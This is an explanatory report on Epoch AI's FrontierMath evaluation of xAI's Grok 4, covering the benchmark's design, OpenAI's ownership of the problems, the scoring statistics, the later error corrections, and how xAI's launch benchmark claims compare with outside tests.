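# Epoch AI's FrontierMath evaluation of Grok 4 (July 2025)

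## FrontierMath, Grok 4 and who paid for the test

In July 2025, the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI tested xAI's new model, Grok 4, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Grok 4 scored 14% and 12% in two runs on the main part, Tiers 1–3, and solved 1 of 48 problems (2%) in a harder extension, Tier 4. xAI paid for the evaluation, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*.

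FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of mathematics problems with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Epoch announced it in November 2024, when the usual mathematics benchmarks were becoming too easy for top models. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that top models scored above 90% on two popular tests, GSM8K and MATH, while none of six leading models solved more than 2% of the new problems.

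### Problems that a program can grade

Epoch built FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Fields medallists and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Each problem had to be new and have a definite answer that a program can check, such as an exact integer, a matrix or a symbolic expression. Besiroglu and colleagues also wanted the problems to be "guessproof", so the answers are large numbers or complicated objects that someone who has not done the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of guessing. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. That was a serious underestimate. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

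The version of FrontierMath used to evaluate Grok 4 had 350 problems. Tiers 1–3 had 300 of them, about a fifth at undergraduate level (Tier 1), two fifths at graduate level (Tier 2) and two fifths at roughly research level (Tier 3). Tier 4 had the other 50, which are research problems that can take experts weeks. Mathematicians wrote or improved most of the Tier 4 problems at a symposium, where a panel of experts tested and approved them. Epoch AI (2026) considers Tier 4 harder to game with shortcuts than the earlier tiers. Epoch has published 10 problems from Tiers 1–3 and 2 from Tier 4 as examples. Grok 4's scores come only from the private set, which contains the remaining 290 problems from Tiers 1–3 and 48 from Tier 4.

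Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the answer format in its methodology notes. A model may reason at length and run its own Python code before submitting a short Python function, `answer()`, which takes no input and must return the solution within 30 seconds. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, regardless of the reasoning.

In one public example, which Epoch rates "high-medium" in difficulty, the solver must find a polynomial p of degree 19. The pairs of complex numbers (x, y) for which p(x) = p(y) always include the line x = y, and for most polynomials the rest form a single curve. The solver needs a p for which the full set breaks into at least three component curves, not all of them straight lines. The obvious candidate, x¹⁹, fails because it gives 19 lines. A few more conditions fix p completely, and the solver has to report p(19).

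The reference solution in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* tracks how the 19 solutions of p(x) = z trade places as z moves around a loop in the complex plane. These exchanges form a group of permutations. Because the degree, 19, is prime, a theorem Burnside published in 1911 implies that either the set has only two components or the group is small. Checking the small groups leaves essentially one candidate, the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 19, a standard object in algebra and numerical analysis. The answer is 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

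Nobody will guess a 25-digit number, but a solver who remembers that Chebyshev polynomials behave this way can compute it in a line of code without proving that nothing else works, which is most of the solution. A correct final answer therefore does not show that the model had a correct proof. Epoch AI saw this with Grok 4 on a 2024 IMO problem that asks for the fewest attempts in which a snail can be guaranteed to cross a board with hidden monsters. In ten tries, Grok 4 gave the correct answer, three, several times, but with a strategy that fails whenever the monsters in two neighbouring columns are diagonally adjacent. Epoch AI marked all ten tries wrong, whereas a grader that checked only the number would have passed several. FrontierMath's guessproof rule would exclude an answer as small as 3, so the risk is smaller there, though the polynomial example suggests that some remains.

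Keeping the problems secret addresses a different worry. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, so once a problem and its solution are online, a model may have seen them in training. Researchers call this contamination, and it means that a high score may reflect memory more than skill. With unpublished problems, a model has to work out the answer. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing what a score consists of. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum essay, complains that a reader without the dataset cannot tell whether a score jumped because the model is better at mathematics or because a batch of problems turned out to need few ideas.

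In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition at MIT for about forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts. Eight teams had four and a half hours to work on 23 FrontierMath problems, with internet access but no generative AI. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team, according to Epoch's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best model on the benchmark, solved 22% of the same problems at its medium setting.

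Grok 4's 12–14% is not directly comparable to those numbers, because 70% of the competition problems came from Tier 3, compared with 40% of the full set. When Epoch reweighted the human results to match the full set, they rose to about 30% for the average team and 52% for all teams together. This correction is doubtful, because the same reweighting would give o4-mini 37% on the full benchmark, where it scored 19%. Also, no team had experts in all four of the advanced fields. It is probably safer to compare Grok 4 with the teams through o4-mini, which did about as well as a single team in the competition and better than Grok 4 on the full set.

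### Grok 4 and Grok 4 Heavy

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, both to subscribers and through an API, the interface through which an outside program sends requests to a model. xAI, in *Grok 4* (2025), put the model's gains down largely to reinforcement learning. In this kind of training a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. xAI had already trained the reasoning version of Grok 3 this way. For Grok 4 it used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 graphics processors, and by its own account spent more than ten times as much computation as before. It also extended the training tasks with checkable answers from mathematics and coding to many other fields.

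Such training rewards definite answers that a program can verify, and FrontierMath's format is similar. Written proofs are harder to verify automatically, and Epoch AI suggests that this is why models of the time did worse on them. FrontierMath therefore probably tests the kind of math that a model like Grok 4 is better at.

xAI offered a second version, Grok 4 Heavy, through a new subscription tier. It runs several agents in parallel on the same question and compares their answers. Heavy had no API in July 2025, and in the web app it tended to search the web, where it often found write-ups of the problems that Epoch wanted it to solve unaided. All the FrontierMath scores given above therefore belong to the standard Grok 4. xAI proposed a rough substitute, which was to sample Grok 4 several times and look at the best solution. Epoch later put the Tier 4 problems to Heavy by hand in the web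 app, and found it behind OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records.

### OpenAI's ownership of the problems

Epoch tested Grok 4 on problems that belong to OpenAI, one of xAI's competitors. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, and later commissioned Tier 4. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. Epoch may run any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show questions or answers to anyone else. OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set, which Epoch keeps to itself.

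For Tiers 1–3, Epoch planned to hold out 50 problems by giving OpenAI only their statements. According to Epoch AI's later *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in those tiers and the solutions to all but 53. In Tier 4, OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch withholds both for the other 20.

OpenAI's role became public late and in stages. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's consent before any public mention of that role, and Epoch did not have it when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI gave consent just before 20 December, when it presented its model o3 with a FrontierMath score of its own. Epoch added a line thanking OpenAI to its paper about seven hours before the presentation, according to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The line did not mention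 ownership or access. In the post, published in January 2025, a contractor on the project complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in the thread that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. The contract only partly explains Epoch's silence, because Epoch acknowledged that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, even if it could not publicly name the company.

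Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Several commenters thought even a firm promise would be inadequate, because a company that can test every trial version of a model on the problems can choose the changes that raise its score without training on any of them. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o1 or o3. If true, this answers the objection for those two models, but Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of OpenAI, did not take the company's word for it. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quoted his demand that OpenAI reveal its arrangements with Epoch and whether it had trained on the material "directly or indirectly".

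A month before the Grok 4 test, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, conceded in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that OpenAI's position as the only AI company with access "has diminished confidence" in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models. xAI had no such access, so there is less reason to suspect Grok 4's score than an OpenAI model's, and a comparison between the two may unfairly favor OpenAI. Problems could still leak during testing, because Epoch has to send the problem statements to the developer's servers to test a model through its API. People in the LessWrong thread disagreed about how likely companies are to retrieve the statements from the logs. The statements don't include solutions, and a leak would mostly affect the scores of later models.

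### What xAI's money bought

xAI paid Epoch for the evaluation and provided compute credits. Epoch AI signed no non-disclosure agreement, kept complete editorial control, and says it publishes all results regardless of how the model performs. The first of these terms was not a formality. Sevilla had written in June that Epoch was considering tests of unreleased models for AI companies, and worried that such agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned.

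The size of the fee is not public. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists xAI for "Model Evaluations" in 2025 without giving an amount. It also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as clients, so Epoch has had commercial ties to at least four of the companies whose models it compares. Google DeepMind commissioned a similar study of Gemini Deep Think's mathematics in 2025.

The test was external because Epoch, rather than xAI, ran and graded it. Calling it "independent" can fairly mean that xAI had no veto over the result or the text. There is some evidence that it had none, since the published evaluation calls some of xAI's launch charts misleading and concludes that Grok 4 "did not shine" on the 2025 IMO.

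Epoch had something to gain. It advertises evaluations as a service in the same document, so it has a reason to keep its clients content, whatever the contract provides. xAI also advised on a setting for the Tier 4 run and supplied its own top-rated solutions to some olympiad problems. If the money had an influence, it is more likely to have affected the written judgement of Grok 4's strengths than the FrontierMath scores. A program marks the FrontierMath answers right or wrong, which leaves little room to favour Grok 4 beyond the choice of settings. Epoch was already publishing scores for notable public models on its own dashboard, so xAI probably paid more for speed and depth than for getting a score at all.

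Epoch cannot share the private problems without OpenAI's permission, so hardly anyone outside Epoch could repeat the test to check that score. The exception is OpenAI, which holds most of the solutions.

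## How Grok 4 was run on FrontierMath and what it scored

Epoch sent the problems to Grok 4 one at a time through xAI's API, using a scaffold, the software that provides a model's instructions and tools and sets its limits during a test. The same model can score differently with another scaffold.

### From prompt to score

Each attempt began with a prompt. Epoch AI has published a later version of it, in which it advises the model to make a plan, explain its reasoning and check its answer against every requirement of the problem. The model's Python code can use eight extra packages for subjects such as algebra, number theory and graphs. The Python tool returns only what the code prints and stops after 30 seconds. Nothing carries over between calls, so the model has to define its variables again each time.

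In July 2025 the scaffold had no web search, so the evaluation didn't test one of Grok 4's strengths. The two mathematicians Epoch AI hired to try the model were very impressed by how it searched the mathematical literature.

The public problem about a polynomial of degree 19 shows what a submission can look like. The prompt would include the problem and the type of answer, here an integer. Suppose that the model has worked out, or remembered, that the polynomial is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial. The values of these polynomials at 19 follow a simple rule. The first two are 2 and 19, and each later value is 19 times the previous one minus the one before that. The model could then submit this:

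```python
def answer():
    a, b = 2, 19
    for _ in range(18):
        a, b = b, 19*b - a
    return b
```

The function returns the correct 25-digit number and earns one point. If its loop had 17 steps instead of 18, it would earn nothing, the same as no submission. Because models can run computations while solving a problem, Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* describes the scores as reflecting "math ability with access to computational tools" rather than pen-and-paper reasoning alone.

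Each attempt also had a budget of 100,000 tokens, which covered both what the model read and what it wrote. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, so the budget was perhaps 75,000 English words. In the later prompt, which has a limit ten times as high, a model that has used 66% of its budget must submit an answer in its next message. If the same proportion applied in July 2025, Grok 4 had to submit its answer after using 66,000 tokens.

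A model that reached the hard limit without submitting an answer scored zero, so some zeros may reflect the limit more than a lack of mathematical ability. Epoch AI noted at the time that more models were hitting the limit and planned to rerun several of them with a higher one. It gave no figure for how often Grok 4 hit the limit.

### Two runs on Tiers 1–3

Epoch ran Grok 4 twice on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. The second run came about because Epoch was hitting timeouts and network errors and was looking for API settings that would give it a complete run, not because it had planned a replication. Grok 4 scored 14% (roughly 40 problems) in one run and 12% (roughly 35) in the other. Epoch considers the two results statistically indistinguishable.

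The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a measured score, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a success rate p on n problems. With p = 0.13 and n = 290, it is about 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 9% to 17%. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.8 points, so a 2-point gap is not unusual.

That formula treats the 290 problems as a random sample of all the problems Epoch might have used. Two runs on the same problems should differ by less than it implies, because a problem that Grok 4 always solves, or never solves, adds no variation between runs. But even if the noise between runs were half as large, the gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors. Averaging the runs does not make the score much more precise, because if the problems happened to suit Grok 4, they would have raised its score in both runs.

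In the run that Epoch recorded on its benchmarking hub, xAI's server sent no response to one problem, and Epoch left that problem unscored. Epoch's rules at the time allowed up to 1% of a run to fail this way. One problem is worth about 0.3 points, so the failure barely affects the score.

Across the two runs, Grok 4 solved six problems that no model run by Epoch AI had solved before. Epoch AI could not say how much of this was noise, but took it as a sign that Grok 4 had some strengths of its own. Luck alone could produce a result like this. If there were 30 problems that no model had solved, and Grok 4 had a 10% chance of solving each one on any attempt, it would solve about six of them on average over two runs. Another model with the same chances would also solve about six, probably different ones. The six problems do show that Grok 4 was not simply a weaker version of o4-mini, but they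 are weak evidence that it had distinctive strengths.

### One of 48 on Tier 4

Grok 4 solved one of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, a problem other models had already solved. Epoch AI lists the score as 2%, with a standard error of 2 points. With so few successes, the usual range of two standard errors on either side makes little sense, since it would run from −2% to 6%.

An exact interval avoids this problem. Its upper end is the success rate at which a model would solve one problem or none only 2.5% of the time:

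(1 − p)⁴⁸ + 48p(1 − p)⁴⁷ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.11.

Its lower end is the rate at which a model would solve at least one problem only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)⁴⁸ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.0005.

The 95% interval is therefore about 0.1% to 11%. Grok 4 was clearly bad at these problems, but the result is consistent with a true solve rate of either 1% or 10%.

The API also caused more trouble here, with requests failing on 8 of the 48 problems because of network errors or timeouts. Epoch was in a hurry, so it moved those attempts straight to scoring, which generally meant they counted as wrong. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored 9 of 48, or 19%, instead of 2%.

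The upper bound of 19% is very unlikely. Without the eight failures, Grok 4 solved 1 problem in 40, or 2.5%, and at that rate it would be expected to solve only 0.2 of the eight. The failures may not have been random, though. Timeouts are more likely when a model spends a long time on a problem, and it may spend longest on problems that are too hard for it or on ones it is slowly getting right. The true score is probably a little above 2%.

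Epoch also followed xAI's advice to cap each response at 128,000 tokens, though it sets no cap by default. The cap probably made no difference, because it was higher than the scaffold's limit for the whole attempt.

### Grok 4 against other models

On Tiers 1–3, Grok 4 scored higher than every other model Epoch had run except o4-mini, not counting scores that OpenAI measured itself. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* covered Epoch's April 2025 results for OpenAI's models, in which o3-mini scored between o4-mini and o3. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) listed the Tier 4 scores as of mid-July.

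| Model | Problems | Score | Standard error | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Tiers 1–3 | 15–19% | about 2 points | 18 April 2025 | TechRepublic |
| Grok 4 | Tiers 1–3 | 14% and 12% | about 2 points | July 2025 | Epoch AI |
| o3 | Tiers 1–3 | about 10% | about 2 points | 18 April 2025 | TechRepublic |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 10% | 2 points | model version of 5 June 2025 | Epoch AI |
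| o4-mini | Tier 4 | 6.3% | 3.5 points | by 16 July 2025 | Wolf |
| Grok 4 | Tier 4 | 2% | 2 points | July 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Tier 4 | 0% | exact 95% interval: 0–7% | by 16 July 2025 | Wolf |

The errors for o3 and o4-mini come from the formula above. The table has no Claude score for Tiers 1–3, but Epoch's ranking implies that any Claude model it had run on those tiers scored lower than Grok 4.

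Most of these gaps could be due to chance. If we take 13% as Grok 4's score, it leads o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3 points, with a standard error of about 2.6. A gap usually has to be roughly twice its standard error to count as significant. Grok 4 trails o4-mini by 2 points if o4-mini's score is at the low end of its range (15%), which is well within chance. At the high end (19%), the gap is 6 points, or two standard errors, which is borderline.

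The models took the same problems, but these calculations treat them as if they had taken different ones. A problem-by-problem comparison would be more sensitive. Grok 4 solved about 38 problems (13%) and o4-mini about 55 (19%). If both solved the same 26, Grok 4 would have solved 12 that o4-mini did not, and o4-mini 29 that Grok 4 did not. A split of 29 to 12 is about 2.7 standard errors from an even one, which would be fairly strong evidence that o4-mini was better. The evidence would be weaker if the overlap were smaller, and the totals do not show how large it was.

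API errors make Gemini 2.5 Pro's score less certain. Epoch retried failed attempts at least ten times, then marked 21 of the 290 problems as wrong. If Gemini had solved all 21, it would have scored about 17%, ahead of Grok 4. If it had solved them at the same rate as the others, it would have gained only two or three problems and scored about 11%. The errors probably did not change the order, but they make Grok 4's small lead even less certain.

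On Tier 4, o4-mini solved three of the 48 problems (6.3%) and Grok 4 solved one. According to Epoch AI, no model had solved any other Tier 4 problem, so Grok 4's one must be among o4-mini's three. This is very weak evidence of a difference between the models. If two equally good models had four correct answers between them, a split at least this uneven would happen about 62% of the time. The problems a model solves can also vary between runs. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 Pro later solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems in total.

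### A larger token budget and a corrected benchmark

On 13 November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold, to a million, because models were increasingly running out of tokens. It reran "a selection of recent, high-performing models". Scores from before and after that date are therefore not directly comparable. The larger budget gives a model more time to think and more chances to check its work, but it would help little if the model had already been submitting its answers early.

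Errors in the problems mattered more. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once across all runs. That month, Epoch AI reported in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that 2% of problems had known, uncorrected errors, and assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative. In January 2026, Epoch corrected two problems in Tier 4. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the old answers, and five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each gained a point, but Grok 4 did not. The other had a mistake in its statement, and Epoch reran it only for models that had scored above 10% on the tier, which excluded Grok 4.

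In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released version 2 on 12 June. It corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. Version 2 has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3, of which 285 are private, and 43 in Tier 4, of which 41 are private.

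Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and reports that scores rose "across the board" while the rankings stayed similar. Higher scores were to be expected, since a model gets no credit for a correct solution if the answer on file is wrong. The stable rankings lend some support to the comparisons from 2025, but only where the gaps were large, because a correction could easily reverse the order of two models separated by a handful of problems.

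It is unclear whether Epoch has rerun Grok 4 on version 2. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces a post in which Epoch announced new scores for "a selection of notable models". The post mentions recent Claude Opus models but not Grok 4.

The scores of o4-mini give a rough idea of how Grok 4 might do on a rerun. Epoch AI's *o4-mini* lists a score of 36% on what appears to be the corrected Tiers 1–3, about twice the model's 2025 score. If the old scores came entirely from the 57% of problems in those tiers that needed no correction, and the models would do equally well on the rest once Epoch had corrected them, an old score of 19% would become about 33%, close to 36%. The same calculation would raise Grok 4's score from 12–14% to about 21–24%. This is only a guess, because it ignores the larger token budget and because some of the flawed problems may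 have been solvable all along, but it suggests that "low teens" understates how much of FrontierMath Grok 4 could do.

Grok 4 would still be far behind the models of 2026. When version 2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which would be 40 of the 41 private problems. By 12 September, GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* shows that version 2 was still current in mid-November.

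Epoch had already started on a replacement. On 1 September it announced FrontierMath Erdős, 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in math* explains that a model must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, and that the problems are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A model can no longer score by finding the right number without a proof, and there is no answer key that could contain errors, although a mistake in translating a problem into Lean could still make that problem invalid.

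## xAI's launch figures and outside tests of the same model

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, calling it "the most intelligent model in the world" and publishing its scores on eight benchmarks. FrontierMath was not among them, so Epoch's results neither confirm nor contradict anything xAI had reported. xAI probably could not have measured a FrontierMath score itself, because it had no access to the private problems.

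### What xAI reported

Three of the benchmarks were American high-school mathematics contests. The AIME and the harder HMMT, a university-run tournament, require short answers, while the USAMO, the national olympiad, requires written proofs. Weights & Biases' *xAI launches Grok 4* gives xAI's scores on the 2025 AIME as 91.7% for Grok 4 without tools, about 98% with Python, and 100% for Grok 4 Heavy. xAI reported a best score of 96.7% on the HMMT and a score of 61.9% for Heavy on the USAMO.

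GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Grok 4 scored 87.5% without tools and Heavy scored 88.9%. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require the model to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Grok 4 scored 15.9%, nearly double the previous best of about 8.6%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Apart from Humanity's Last Exam, the remaining two benchmarks tested coding and running a simulated vending-machine business.

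Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 disciplines. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives xAI's scores as 25.4% for Grok 4 alone, 38.6% with tools such as web search and code, and 44.4% for Heavy. xAI also advertised a score of 50.7% for Heavy on the exam's text-only questions. The day after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison could not tell whether the published results were for Grok 4 or Heavy.

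### Which figures held up

The ARC-AGI-2 score has the best outside support. Before the launch, xAI took its results to the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the benchmark. Its president, Greg Kamradt, told Scientific American that the foundation then tested Grok 4 on data xAI could not see, confirmed the results and approved xAI's slide.

Outside tests also supported xAI's AIME and HMMT scores without Python. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on recent mathematics contests, with four attempts per problem. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) report in *MathArena* that Grok 4 scored 90.8% on the AIME, less than one point below xAI's figure. Across the contest's 30 problems, that gap is about one answer in 120. On the HMMT, Grok 4 scored 92.5%, the highest of any model they tested. Epoch AI found xAI's results on both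 contests statistically indistinguishable from MathArena's.

Reproducing a score doesn't rule out contamination. The 2025 AIME and HMMT took place in February, five months before Grok 4's release, so its training data could have included the problems and answers. Balunović and colleagues found that many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than their 2025 results would predict, after adjusting for how human contestants did in each year. The effect was much smaller for the HMMT, probably because it is less famous. They also found problems online that closely resembled 8 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, but only 1 on the HMMT. Grok 4's HMMT score is therefore better evidence of skill than its AIME score.

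Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of AI models, also found Grok 4 ahead of Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro on GPQA Diamond, the most widely used version of GPQA, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. The lead was small in xAI's own figures, which gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.4% without tools, 1.1 points less than Grok 4, or about two of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. Grok 4 did not beat OpenAI and Google by a wide margin on GPQA, although The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI’s new AI model* reported that xAI's founder, Elon Musk, claimed such a margin on several benchmarks.

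Artificial Analysis scored Grok 4 at 24% on Humanity's Last Exam. The right comparison is probably with the 25.4% that xAI reported without tools, and the 1.4-point difference is small enough to be due to chance. xAI's 44.4% was for Grok 4 Heavy with tools. xAI's higher scores had not appeared on the exam's own leaderboard when Scientific American wrote about them.

| Test and setting | xAI's figure | Outside result | Outcome |
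|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, Grok 4, no tools | 91.7% | Balunović and colleagues: 90.8% ± 5.2 | Reproduced |
| AIME 2025, Grok 4, Python | about 98% | None | Unconfirmed, and Epoch AI rejects the setting |
| HMMT 2025 | up to 96.7% | Balunović and colleagues: 92.5% ± 4.7 without tools | Reproduced without tools |
| GPQA, Grok 4, no tools | 87.5% | Artificial Analysis: ahead of three leading rivals | Lead reproduced |
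| Humanity's Last Exam, Grok 4, no tools | 25.4% | Artificial Analysis: 24% | Reproduced, if the settings matched |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Grok 4, tools | 38.6% | None | Unconfirmed |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Heavy | 44.4%, or 50.7% on text-only questions | None | Not testable through an API |
| ARC-AGI-2, Grok 4 | 15.9% | ARC Prize Foundation: confirmed on hidden data | Reproduced |
| USAMO 2025, Heavy | 61.9% | None for Heavy; Grok 4 scored 12% and 21% on the similar 2025 IMO | Not testable, with a less flattering result nearby |
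| FrontierMath | None | Epoch AI: 12–14% on Tiers 1–3, 2% on Tier 4 | No claim to check |

The ± figures are 95% intervals. Outsiders reproduced scores only for the standard Grok 4, while the most striking claims were about Grok 4 Heavy, which had no API.

The broader claim that Grok 4 was the world's most intelligent model depends on what people want from a model. Artificial Analysis ranked it first on an index that combines several benchmarks, slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. But on Yupp, a site where people compare models on their own requests, it ranked 66th, below Grok 3. Yupp attributed this to Grok 4's slowness, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.5 was also very slow and ranked first.

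### Python and the AIME

Epoch AI considered some of xAI's charts misleading. One of its two objections was to the scores Grok 4 got on the AIME and HMMT while using Python. Contestants must solve these problems by hand, and the organisers do not try to make them hard for someone with a computer.

For example, the task in Problem 15 of the 2025 AIME is to count the ordered triples (a, b, c) of positive integers up to 3⁶ = 729 for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷ = 2187. The answer is the last three digits of the total.

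To solve it by hand, start with remainders on division by 9. A cube leaves 0, 1 or 8, and it leaves 0 only when the number itself is a multiple of 3. Three such remainders add up to a multiple of 9 only if they are all 0, or if they are 0, 1 and 8 in some order. That leaves three cases:

- **Exactly one number is a multiple of 3.** There are 3 positions for it and 243 values it can take. One of the other numbers can be any of the 486 non-multiples of 3. The last number then has exactly one possible value, because the 486 non-multiples all have different cubes modulo 2187, and these cubes cover every remainder that is 1 or 8 modulo 9. This gives 3 × 243 × 486 = 354,294 triples.
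- **All three are multiples of 3, but only one is a multiple of 9.** Divide each number by 3. The new numbers go up to 243, and their cubes must add up to a multiple of 81. The same argument applies, except that the last number now has 9 possible values. This gives 3 × 81 × 162 × 9 = 354,294 triples.
- **All three are multiples of 9.** Divide each by 9. The new numbers go up to 81, and their cubes only have to add up to a multiple of 3, which happens for one triple in three. This gives 81³ / 3 = 177,147 triples.

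The total is 885,735, so the answer is 735. With Python, none of this is necessary:

```python
tally = [0] * 2187
for a in range(1, 730):
    tally[a**3 % 2187] += 1

count = 0
for a in range(1, 730):
    for b in range(1, 730):
        count += tally[-(a**3 + b**3) % 2187]
print(count % 1000)
```

The program counts how often each remainder occurs among the cubes. For every pair (a, b), it then looks up how many values of c complete the sum. It checks about half a million pairs and prints 735 in about a second.

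Epoch AI gave Grok 4 this problem 100 times without tools, and it answered correctly twice. With Python, it would presumably answer correctly nearly every time. In xAI's figures, Python raised Grok 4's AIME score by about 7 points, or two problems out of 30, so two problems like this one would account for the whole gain.

Balunović and colleagues let models run code on 20 recent problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. Grok 4 scored 47.5%, against 43.75% for o4-mini and 12.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With so few problems, Grok 4's lead over o4-mini is too small to mean much, but its lead over Gemini is clear. So Grok 4 could use code well, and the AIME was a poor test of that because its problems don't call for a computer.

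Even without Python, Grok 4 tends to solve problems by computation. It was the first model in MathArena's tests to solve an HMMT problem about two random points in a regular hexagon, which asks how likely the line through them is to cross a pair of opposite sides. The reference solution starts with a similar problem for triangles, then rectangles, and builds up to the hexagon. Grok 4 instead put the hexagon on a coordinate grid and worked out a quadruple integral. Epoch AI considered this method sound, though a contestant would probably run out of time. It attributed Grok 4's progress on such contests to longer and more reliable calculations, and found little that a human would call creative.

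### Who graded the USAMO proofs

Epoch AI also objected that xAI had graded its own USAMO proofs. The USAMO has six problems worth seven points each, so a score of 61.9% is 26 points out of 42. xAI told Epoch AI that Heavy reliably solved the two easiest problems and one of medium difficulty, and sometimes earned five or six points on each of the two hardest.

Three full solutions are worth 21 points, so the remaining five or so must have come mostly from partial credit on the hardest problems. Without that partial credit, Heavy would have scored about 50%, roughly the same as the next-best model on xAI's chart. That was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think at 49.4%, a score Google had also graded itself. Heavy's lead therefore depended on how generously xAI's graders scored incomplete proofs.

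Epoch AI looked at the solutions to the hard problems that xAI had rated highest. In one problem, Alice must choose a rule for building roads that connect all of an infinite set of cities without crossing. Grok 4 Heavy used a known construction, the Gabriel graph, which joins two points if the circle whose diameter is the segment between them contains no other point. It got further than earlier models, but one step of its argument works only for a finite number of cities. Epoch AI thought any credit would mostly reward background knowledge.

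The other problem is to divide a circle of cupcakes among several people so that each person is satisfied. The cupcakes must stay whole, but Grok 4 Heavy misapplied a theorem from geometry and proved only that a division exists if people can share cupcakes. Epoch AI saw no obvious way to repair the proof and would have graded it more harshly than the first solution.

Epoch AI's preferred standard is for outsiders to grade proofs with a common marking scheme, without knowing which model wrote them. Failing that, a company could publish its marking scheme in advance and release the proofs and scores afterwards. No AI company met this standard in July 2025, not even those that had the official IMO graders mark their models' work, because nobody published the marking schemes or detailed marks.

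Epoch AI thought neither objection undermined the overall conclusion that Grok 4 had reached the frontier of AI mathematics. This seems right for the short-answer contests, since Grok 4's scores without Python were among the best. The USAMO claim is less well supported, but even if Heavy had earned no points on the hard problems, it would still have matched the best earlier result on that contest.

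### The 2025 IMO

The 2025 IMO took place about a week after Grok 4's release, so Grok 4 could not have seen the problems in training. MathArena tested the model on all six problems. MathArena's graders wrote a marking scheme modelled on the official one, and two judges marked each proof without knowing which model had written it.

Each model submitted four proofs per problem. For each proof, it wrote 32 attempts and picked one by comparing them in pairs in a knockout tournament. Epoch AI regarded the method as a rough stand-in for Heavy, which also compares several attempts at the same problem.

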